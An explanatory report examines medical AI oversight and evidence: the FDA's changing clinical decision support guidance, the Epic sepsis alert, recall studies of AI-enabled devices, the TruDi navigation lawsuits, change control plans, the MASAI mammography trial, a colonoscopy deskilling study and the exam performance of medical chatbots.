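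The FDA did not publish final guidance on the four criteria until September 2022, about four years after Epic's model came on the market. Hospitals could easily adopt the model because it came with record software they already used. Outside doctors could not readily judge it because Epic's performance figures were in confidential documents that had not been peer-reviewed. Wong and colleagues note in their 2026 study that hospitals commonly introduce sepsis models without testing them on their own patients.

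In its 2022 guidance, the FDA made clear that it considered sepsis alerts to be devices. Arnold & Porter (2022), a law firm, suggested that the stricter policy might be a response to concerns about the accuracy of tools built into health records. Guidance describes how the agency interprets the law but does not itself create legal duties. Some developers have gone through review, and Bhargava and colleagues (2024) describe a sepsis tool from another developer that the FDA has authorised.

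### What the FDA changed in January 2026

As part of Criterion 3 in its 2022 guidance, the FDA asked how automated the software was and how quickly the professional had to decide. A high degree of automation or little time to decide suggested that the software would replace a doctor's judgement and encourage overreliance, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022).

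The FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 and a corrected version on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) explains that the agency moved overreliance and time pressure from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4. Mondaq (2026) reports that the agency removed them as factors, which is true only of Criterion 3. The agency now reasons that a professional who must act urgently has no time to review the basis for a recommendation. Software must meet all four criteria to be exempt, so failing the fourth has the same effect as failing the third.

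The new guidance does not exempt Epic's alert. Its examples of medical devices still include software that detects sepsis from a patient's records and sounds an alarm (FDA, 2026).

The larger change affects software for less urgent decisions. In 2022 the FDA treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a specific disease. The agency now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This includes some risk scores. A tool that uses smoking, blood pressure and a blood test to predict heart attacks and similar events over several years can go on sale without review, but a tool that predicts them for the next 24 hours can't. The guidance doesn't set a cutoff between those two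 periods.

The FDA also relaxed what it expects developers to tell doctors. A summary of the software's general approach may now be enough, provided it is as detailed as the user needs. The FDA still recommends that developers describe the data behind the software and the results of any clinical studies.

### Arguments for and against the change

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The old rule on single recommendations was hard to defend. If a patient's allergies and test results leave only one suitable antibiotic, adding unsuitable ones to the list does not make the software safer. Former commissioner Scott Gottlieb and others warned that developers might limit what their products could do to avoid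 regulation, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Many lawyers also thought the 2022 guidance had narrowed the exemption more than Congress intended.

Some critics think the FDA should have gone further and dropped its concern about overreliance. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that doctors routinely make urgent decisions, and that the agency still supports its position with a single 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute. That is weak support for a rule about hospitals. But the Epic alert shows why time pressure matters even without a theory of how people respond to machines, because a doctor who receives eight alerts for every real case of sepsis can't spend long investigating each one.

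Gonzalez and Newberger ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They agree that the agency was often too cautious about low-risk software, but warn that risk scores can endanger patients if they haven't been properly validated. The FDA also made the changes without asking for public comment. Only a year earlier, it had defended some of the positions it now relaxed when it rejected a formal petition, according to another article in National Law Review.

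The concern about validation is more serious, because time to think does not help a doctor detect the kind of error that affected Epic's first model. If a score puts a patient's five-year risk of a heart attack at 20% when the true figure is 10%, the doctor has no way to notice, even after reading the patient's whole file, because either figure is compatible with whatever happens to that patient. Only a study of many patients would reveal the error. The guidance recommends that developers disclose such studies, but the FDA does not check them before exempt software goes on sale.

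Review before sale would catch a model that fails everywhere, but it can't show how well a model will work in each hospital. Epic's second version needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory to catch the same share of cases. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. A hospital can find a suitable threshold by first running the model on its own patients without sending alerts to staff, as Mass General Brigham did.

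## Medical devices with AI and their recalls

Epic sold its first sepsis model without an FDA review. The exemption for decision support generally doesn't cover AI that reads scans, guides a surgeon's instruments or detects abnormal heart rhythms, so makers of these devices need the agency's authorisation before selling them. Most get it by comparing their product with an older one, often without a new trial in patients.

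The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Two years earlier it had 903. About three-quarters of the entries are for radiology. None uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The agency builds the list by searching regulatory documents for AI-related terms and says it is incomplete, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Many entries are programs that run on ordinary computers, but others are machines or implants in which AI is only one component. The recall figures can therefore include recalls for faults that have nothing to do with AI.

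### Clearance by comparison

The FDA authorises AI devices by three routes: 510(k) clearance, De Novo requests and premarket approval. For 510(k) clearance, the company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not make the new device less safe or effective. De Novo requests are for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. Premarket approval, the strictest route, is for high-risk devices, and the company must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right.

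Of the 903 devices on the list in August 2024, 877 (97%) had 510(k) clearance and 22 had De Novo authorization, according to Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*. The remaining four would have had premarket approval.

Suppose a company writes software to find suspicious spots on lung scans. It might choose as its predicate an older program that does the same job, then run the new program on several hundred stored scans that radiologists have already marked. If the results are good enough, the company can get clearance without enrolling any new patients.

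Comparison with a predicate is sensible for small improvements to a well-understood product, since a full trial for each one would delay useful changes, but it is less convincing when the technology is new. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that makers of AI devices cite predicates that had no AI. A predicate may itself have reached the market through comparison with an older device. If each device's sensitivity could be, say, 2 percentage points lower than its predicate's, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% in five generations, even though every device had passed its comparison.

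Companies often disclose little about how they tested their devices. Hayes reports that 505 of the 903 devices (56%) had a clinical performance study when the FDA authorised them. Companies said they had done no such study for almost a quarter of the devices, and the public documents for the remaining fifth don't show whether one was done. The most common design was retrospective, in which researchers run the software on stored records. Such a study can measure accuracy well if the records resemble the patients the device will be used on, but it can't show what a doctor will do with the output. Fewer than a third of the studies gave any information about results by sex, and fewer than a quarter gave any by age group.

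### Recalls of 60 devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%), counting each recall once for every device it covered. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the events, and a loss or delay of some function caused 44. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards. At the end of the study, 108 of the recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

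Of the 182 events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, which the researchers say is about double the figure for all 510(k) devices. This comparison concerns how soon after clearance recalls happen, so it does not show that companies recall AI devices twice as often as others, though Reuters describes it as twice the "recall rate".

Recalls of AI devices tend to come early, though a simple count can exaggerate this. The number of devices has grown so quickly that many were new when the study ended, and a device that has been on sale for ten months can only have had an early recall. The study's survival curve is a better guide because it allows for the different lengths of time on the market. By this estimate, 3.4% of devices have their first recall within a year of clearance, another 3.1% over the next two years, and 1.7% over the two years after that. The risk is therefore about twice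 as high in the first year as in each of the next two.

Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If companies recalled 4% of validated devices, for example, this ratio would imply recalls of about 10% of the others. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Both estimates adjust for the device's medical specialty and whether it received clearance before 2020.

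### A second study with a weaker result

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed the 903 devices on the earlier list until August 2024. They counted 43 recalled devices, compared with 60 in the other study. The two lists were only three months apart, so the two research teams probably matched devices to recalls differently.

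Devices without a reported study again did worse. The last column of the table gives the model's estimate for a typical radiology device that combines software with hardware and has no reported problems:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated chance of recall within a year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2% to 12.7%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6% to 16.8%) |
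| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6% to 19.2%) |

In the raw counts, companies recalled devices without a reported study three times as often as devices with one. Most of that gap disappears after adjustment for other differences. The adjusted hazard ratio is 1.39, meaning that at any given time a device without a reported study is 39% more likely to be recalled than a device with one. The 95% interval, 0.84 to 3.52, includes 1, which would mean no difference. Ren and colleagues still describe the risk as higher because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

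Hardware had a much stronger link to recalls. Companies recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of the stand-alone programs. The hazard ratio was 4.45, with a confidence interval well above 1.

The adjusted figure could also be too low. The statistical method pulls weak effects towards zero to avoid false discoveries. The model also adjusts for whether users or manufacturers had reported problems with the device. If a poorly tested device has a fault that leads to reports and then to a recall, adjusting for those reports removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

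### Would more trials have prevented the recalls?

Tinglong Dai, the senior researcher on the study by Lee and colleagues, thinks the lack of trials is one of the main causes of the recalls. He told MedTech Dive that companies don't run trials because the FDA doesn't require them. The lack of trials is a plausible cause because most of the recall events involved wrong diagnoses or measurements, which a good clinical study might catch, but neither study can establish that it led to the recalls.

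The most important missing figure is how often hospitals use each device. Suppose two devices have the same fault, which appears once in 10,000 uses. If doctors use one 100 times a year and the other 100,000 times, the fault will probably stay hidden in the first and appear about ten times a year in the second, so only the second company is likely to issue a recall. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recall events and 99% of the recalled units. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Larger sales could produce the same pattern, and the researchers did not adjust for them. If widely sold devices also tend to lack reported trials, sales could explain part of the link between the lack of reported trials and recalls.

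A recall also requires someone to find the fault and act on it, so a company that monitors its products carefully may issue more recalls than one that doesn't. Some companies may correct faults through ordinary software updates, which the study left out unless they were labelled as recalls. A company may also have run a trial that the public summary doesn't mention.

*PROACTIVE-AI* describes a recall-prediction model whose strongest predictor was the number of patients in clinical trials, which seems to support Dai. However, the model uses the dataset from Lee and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation.

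Comparing similar devices with similar sales would give better evidence. The FDA could also introduce a trial requirement for some types of device before others and see whether recalls fell. Trials would still miss rare faults. By the rule of three, a trial of 300 patients without a serious failure rules out only a failure rate above 1%.

Dai and his colleagues propose requiring tests in people before clearance, or issuing clearances that expire unless the company provides further evidence. Dai suggested a limit of five years. An expiring clearance would let companies use data from thousands of real patients, and the case for it does not depend on trials preventing recalls. But it would leave patients exposed to an untested device in the meantime, and the risk of a recall is highest in the first year.

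### The TruDi navigation system

Surgeons reach the sinuses through the nose and work close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which supply the brain with blood. A navigation system shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to its TruDi Navigation System, which had been on the market for about three years. Acclarent said the software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates "the shortest, valid path between two points" chosen by the surgeon.

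Before the change, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. By November 2025 it had received at least 100 more reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, according to Reuters. The reports describe injuries to at least 10 people, most of which allegedly happened because the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. In one case, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. In another, the fluid that surrounds the brain reportedly leaked from the patient's nose. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a carotid artery.

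Reports rose roughly ninefold, from about 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in the next four). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase. If the reports are independent, eight in three years is compatible with a long-run average of at most about 16 every three years. That rate would produce about 21 reports in four years, far fewer than 100.

The increase doesn't show that AI made the system more dangerous. The reports don't include the number of operations in which surgeons used TruDi. If that number also rose ninefold, the number of reports per operation stayed the same. That would be a large rise, but sales of a new product can grow quickly from a low base. Lawsuits and publicity can prompt more reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident. Sinus surgery can cause leaks of brain fluid and damage to the carotid artery even without a navigation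 system.

It is also unclear how the AI could have caused the errors. The reports mostly concern the location of instruments, whereas Acclarent described the machine learning as identifying anatomy and planning a path. The software could mislead a surgeon by mislabelling the tissue around an instrument, even if it tracked the instrument correctly. The fault could also lie in the tracking, in how staff aligned the scan with the patient, or in some other change in the same software release.

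Both stroke patients sued in Texas over operations in June 2022 and May 2023. One claims that the product was "arguably safer" before the change, and the other that Acclarent wanted AI as a marketing tool and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these claims, and a court order keeps some of the supporting material secret. The 80% figure would also mean little unless we knew what Acclarent measured, because mislabelling one structure in five is a very different error from drawing imperfect boundaries around structures.

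The same surgeon performed both operations, so the software is not the only thing the cases have in common. He had also worked as a consultant for Acclarent, which paid him more than $550,000 between 2014 and 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI caused any of the injuries. It says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Integra is right about the reports, but this is not evidence that the system was safe. Both lawsuits were continuing in February 2026, and no ruling or FDA finding on the cause appears to have been reported since.

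The manufacturer could help settle the question by publishing the number of operations performed with each software version. Investigators could then compare injury rates before and after the change. They would also need the system's logs for each injury to see whether the surgeon had the AI features on and whether the displayed position was wrong.

### What adverse-event reports miss

The TruDi reports come from an FDA database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report certain problems to it, while doctors and nurses can choose to. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the AI device list. Of these, 115 (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The true share could be higher, because many reports give little detail and a surgeon may not know whether a wrong reading came from the software or a sensor.

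Reports can also make a device look worse than it is. At least 16 reports said Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It blamed some of the others on how data were displayed, but declined to explain each case fully, so outsiders can't check its conclusion. Another report said Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, attached the wrong labels to parts of the fetus. Its owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did not indicate a safety problem.

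The most serious gap is errors that nobody notices. If software fails to mark a tumour and the radiologist misses it too, the patient may not learn of the tumour for a year, and by then nobody may connect the late diagnosis with the software. In the study by Ren and colleagues, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching problem report in MAUDE or in the safety notices that manufacturers publish in Europe.

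Recalls were much more common among devices that appeared in both sources. Companies had recalled 8 of these 16 devices. The reports would not necessarily have predicted the recalls, because a European notice announces a manufacturer's corrective action and may concern the same fault as the American recall. The researchers also included notices whether they came before or after the recall. Problems related to how people used the device had one of the strongest links to recalls of any problem type, although the estimate was very uncertain. Such problems could arise when hospitals use a device in conditions that differ from those in which it was tested.

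### Updating a model within agreed limits

A company that sells a learned model will want to retrain it as more data arrive. A significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to the FDA, which would make frequent updates slow and expensive. A predetermined change control plan lets the company describe future changes in its original submission, and the agency approves them together with the device. The company can then make those changes without a new submission.

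The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the plan's three parts. The first lists the specific changes. The second sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The FDA's August 2025 version of the guidance keeps this structure.

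In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer wants to retrain an intensive-care alarm that detects when a patient is becoming unstable. The aim is to reduce false alarms without missing more patients, so the plan sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of sensitivity it allows. If the original alarm catches 90% of unstable patients and the margin is 2 percentage points, the company must show with 95% confidence that the new version catches at least 88%. If the new version catches 90% of 300 unstable patients in a test, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 93%, so the new version fails. With the same result in 1,000 patients, the interval runs from about 88.1% to 91.9%, and it passes. The company must also show a significant fall in false alarms.

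The company then notices that the retrained model can predict instability before it begins. It can't advertise this ability without a new submission, because the approved plan covered only detection and included no method for testing predictions. The agency's other examples draw similar lines:

| Device | Permitted under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Using two more smartphones whose cameras meet the agreed specification | Using a thermal camera, or giving the software to patients |
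| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Retraining it to catch more misplaced tubes, and using it with more X-ray machines | Using it to look for collapsed lungs |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining it for a particular group of patients at some hospitals | Making the same change but judging the results against a different reference standard |

The ventilator example shows that the company must follow the agreed method as well as make an agreed change. Otherwise it could choose an easier test after seeing the results. The test data must also be separate from the training data. If a new version fails for reasons connected with the plan, the company must not release it.

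Under the guidance, the company also has to test each new version against both the previous version and the original, so that small losses don't add up. Five updates that each lose 2 percentage points would all pass a comparison with the previous version, but the second would fail a comparison with the original. If a later device uses this one as its predicate, its maker must normally compare it with the version from before the planned changes.

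Such a plan is stricter than the American rules for driving software, which let Waymo change how its cars treat school buses without anyone's approval. The plan's main weakness is that its tests cover only what the company and the FDA thought to measure. An alarm could become worse for children while keeping its overall sensitivity, and the tests would miss this unless they checked children separately. The FDA will also consider plans in which the software updates itself or adapts to each hospital. Local versions may suit their patients better, but a good record at one hospital is then weaker evidence about the version at another.

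To judge a plan in advance, the FDA needs people who understand how learned models fail, and it has lost many of them. About 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main technical unit left during the government's cuts in early 2025, according to Reuters. Two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. A spokesperson for the health department said the FDA was still recruiting and applied the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product.

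### Monitoring after sale

The FDA expects companies with a change control plan to keep checking their devices' safety and performance after release. Its guidance suggests that the plan might cover how the company will link adverse events to a particular update, notice if the model becomes worse for one group of patients, and track wrong diagnoses that don't meet the definition of an adverse event. It might also cover whether the company can return devices to an earlier version. These are recommendations, and a company may instead explain why it does not need to monitor performance beyond the usual controls.

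Counting complaints is not enough to detect a gradual decline in accuracy. Suppose a group of hospitals uses the feeding-tube software and sees 50 misplaced tubes a month. The software normally catches 90% of them and misses about five. The hospitals could investigate whenever it misses ten or more in a month. If the software's accuracy hasn't changed, chance alone would trigger an investigation in only about 2.5% of months. If the software began catching only 80%, perhaps because of a new X-ray machine, the hospitals would have a 56% chance of noticing in the first month and an 80% chance within two.

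This works only if a person also checks the X-rays that the software did not flag, because those include any misplaced tubes it missed. It also requires enough cases, and a hospital with five misplaced tubes a month would need ten months to collect 50, by which time the company might have released another version. Small hospitals would therefore have to pool their results and record which version of the software produced each one.

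## Randomised trials of AI in cancer screening

Many medical AI devices reach clinics without a new trial in patients, but AI for breast screening has been tested in one. In 2021 and 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read with or without AI. When its main result came out in January 2026, no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography had reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

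European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, because one may see a cancer that the other overlooks. This takes a lot of specialist time, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. A radiologist may look at hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer. Using AI in place of some of the second readings would save time, but it could also lead to more missed cancers.

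### How the Swedish trial used AI

In the trial described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), a program called Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were instructed to display the marks only after looking at the scan without them. The software never made the final decision.

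In the other group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's scans to read. Because women were randomly assigned to AI-supported reading, the two groups were similar in age and reason for screening. The studies linking sepsis alerts to survival were not randomised.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
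|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms. Readings fell this much because only 7% of the scans scored 10 and needed a second reader.

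The advantage was less clear earlier in the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that screening the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists later became better at working with the software, though chance could also explain the change.

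Finding more cancers is not always a benefit. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have troubled the woman, and treating them does harm. Finding such cancers is called overdiagnosis. The AI group had no more low-grade "in situ" cancers, the early growths most likely to be harmless, than the control group. But 33 of its 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes the small size of most of the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. However, both earlier detection and overdiagnosis would produce small tumours, and counting the cancers found can't distinguish between them.

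### Interval cancers and the 20% margin

An interval cancer is a cancer that screening did not find but doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. The interval cancer rate is a better measure of safety than the detection rate because it includes cancers that screening missed. If the software gives a low score to a scan with a visible tumour, and the only radiologist to read it also misses the tumour, the mistake won't appear in the detection count. But the tumour may cause symptoms a year later and count as an interval cancer.

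Interval cancers are also more aggressive and more often fatal than those found at screening, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. Some grow so fast that nothing was visible on the earlier scan, so even perfect reading would not prevent every interval cancer.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 cancers) and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (about 93).

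The trial aimed to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, the non-inferiority margin. This required the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the rate with AI to the rate in the control group to be below 1.2. The ratio was 0.88, with an interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so AI narrowly met the criterion.

Choosing the margin means judging how large an increase in interval cancers would be acceptable in return for fewer readings. At the Swedish rate, a 20% increase would mean one extra interval cancer for about every 2,800 women screened.

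The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. Some accounts claim more. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), calls the 12% reduction a "clinically relevant improvement". *MASAI RCT*, a page by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, describes a "noninferior reduction", which confuses non-inferiority with a reduction. According to Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing* (2026), the researchers wrote that the study was "not powered to show superiority". At the trial's interval cancer rates, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a 12% reduction.

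ScreenPoint also emphasises that the AI group had 27% fewer interval cancers of the types with a poorer outlook (43 versus 59). A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 14% of the time.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, or about 33 fewer at the favourable end of the confidence interval. Many of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have appeared at the next screening, and others perhaps never. If AI mostly finds cancers earlier, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers, and especially fewer advanced ones, at their next screening. MASAI has reported on only one round, so its results cannot yet show whether this happens.

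The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% is weaker evidence of benefit than it appears, because the trial calculated sensitivity as the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found, including any harmless ones. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

### Accurate software and better screening

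Researchers can measure software's accuracy by running it on stored scans. For example, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran a program on the earlier mammograms of 429 women who were later diagnosed with interval cancers. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Transpara correctly classifies about half of interval cancers in such tests. But the best estimate from the MASAI trial is that using Transpara reduced interval cancers by only 12%.

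Much of the difference comes from what radiologists do with the output. In a clinic, fewer than one scan in 100 leads to a cancer diagnosis, so a radiologist has to dismiss most warnings. Radiologists in MASAI were told to recall every woman whose scan was in the top 1% of risk, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women. This kept false alarms down, but it also meant a cancer the software had flagged could go undiagnosed.

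The way a clinic uses the software also matters. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies in which detection rose by only 4% to 5%, compared with 29% in MASAI. In a Swedish study of 55,581 women, one radiologist and an AI program replaced two radiologists, and the program sent suspicious scans to a meeting of radiologists. A Hungarian study of 15,953 women used AI alongside double reading. Different software may explain part of the gap, but radiologists in MASAI also saw the risk score before they read a scan. This was meant to make them more alert to high-risk scans and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones.

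This deliberately uses people's tendency to follow a machine, and it could backfire if the software scores a type of cancer too low. Lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, were the only common type that the AI group found less often (31 compared with 40). The difference could easily be due to chance, but screening programmes should check for it.

### Beyond four Swedish clinics

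MASAI used one make of X-ray machine and one AI product at four sites in southwest Sweden. All but two of the radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening mammograms. Less experienced radiologists might miss more cancers when reading alone, or defer more to a low AI score. Sweden also recalls unusually few women for further tests, about 2% in the trial compared with about 6% in a Spanish study, so AI could affect the number of false alarms differently elsewhere.

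ScreenPoint had set the software to give each score to about a tenth of scans, but only 7% of the Swedish scans scored 10. In another country the share scoring 10 could be larger, which would save fewer readings, or smaller, which would leave more scans with one reader.

The trial tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara, and a hospital that buys the product now may get a later version. Tests on stored scans can show whether a new version is at least as accurate as the old one, but not whether radiologists will respond to it in the same way.

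Evidence from other countries is growing, but most of it comes from studies without random assignment. The European position paper cites two such studies, in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* examines routine use in Germany's programme, which also uses double reading. Such studies include more varied clinics than MASAI did, but if radiologists choose when to use AI, the scans they read with it may differ from those they read without it.

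The UK began a much larger trial in November 2026. The trial, called EDITH, will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* says it will run at 30 sites, cost £10 million and test whether one specialist can read most scans instead of two.

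The UK programme carries out about 2.1 million screenings a year, according to Gulf News' *UK launches major trial to test AI in breast cancer screening*. At Swedish rates, MASAI's confidence interval is compatible with anything from about 1,300 fewer interval cancers a year to 670 more, so there is good reason to run a larger trial before changing the whole programme. If half the women in EDITH have AI-supported reading and the Swedish rates hold, the trial would have about a 58% chance of confirming a 12% reduction. The real chance may be higher, because British women are screened every three years, which leaves more time for interval cancers to appear.

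### Did AI make Polish doctors worse?

Doctors who get used to AI may become worse at working without it, even if it improves results while they use it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The software then switched on or off automatically depending on the date.

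The researchers compared roughly the three months before the software arrived with the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with the software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with the software on | 734 | 25.3% |

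Without AI, detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The researchers suggest that doctors came to rely on the software and grew less attentive without it. Some experiments support this idea. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies when they had AI, and in another, they found fewer cancers on mammograms when they expected AI support.

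But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, and they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come.

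Detection with the software on was also lower than before. In 20 randomised trials, AI raised adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points on average, so if doctors had only lost unaided skill, detection with AI should have stayed near 28% or risen. A change in patients or workload would lower detection both with and without AI, but doctors becoming less attentive in general could do the same. Detection fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, which can happen because an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three.

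The effect on patients is uncertain too. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, so the fall was in less serious growths. The detection rate also left out another kind of growth, sessile serrated lesions. A Dutch study linked how often doctors find these lesions to patients' later risk of bowel cancer, and Levartovsky and Kopylov cite it in a letter replying to the paper.

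By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings "a reassuring signal". To test whether AI caused the 6-point fall in unaided detection, researchers could introduce the software at randomly chosen centres and measure unaided detection at centres with and without it over the same months. If detection also fell by 6 points at the centres without the software, AI would not be the explanation.

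Budzyń and colleagues point out that a loss of skill would also affect earlier randomised trials. If the same doctors work with and without AI, and using AI makes them worse at working without it, the control group's results will be too low and the trial will overstate AI's benefit. MASAI could have this problem, because its radiologists read for both groups. Its results show no clear sign of it, since the control group's detection rate was 5.1 per 1,000 among the first 80,033 women and 5.0 per 1,000 in the whole trial.

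Clinics still need doctors who can work unaided, because software sometimes fails. In the MASAI trial, the software failed to analyse 342 scans, and radiologists read them in the standard way. At the same failure rate, a programme the size of the UK's would have about 13,500 such scans a year. The programme could check whether its radiologists were keeping their skills by regularly giving them old scans with known results to read without AI.

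## Chatbots that give medical advice

Chatbots will answer almost any medical question from anyone, whereas the breast-screening software in the MASAI trial did one task for trained radiologists. They run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to write plausible replies. By 2024, about one in six American adults asked chatbots for health information at least once a month, according to surveys cited in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues. The models behind these chatbots do very well in medical exams, but studies with patients and clinicians have had more mixed results.

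### What exam scores leave out

In a February 2026 paper, Bean and colleagues describe language models' scores on medical licensing exams as nearly perfect. One common test, MedQA, uses multiple-choice questions from such exams, and the pass mark is about 60%.

An exam question contains every fact needed to answer it, chosen by someone who already knows the answer, but patients have to work out for themselves which symptoms to mention. Public exam questions can also end up in a model's training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. The FDA raises this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

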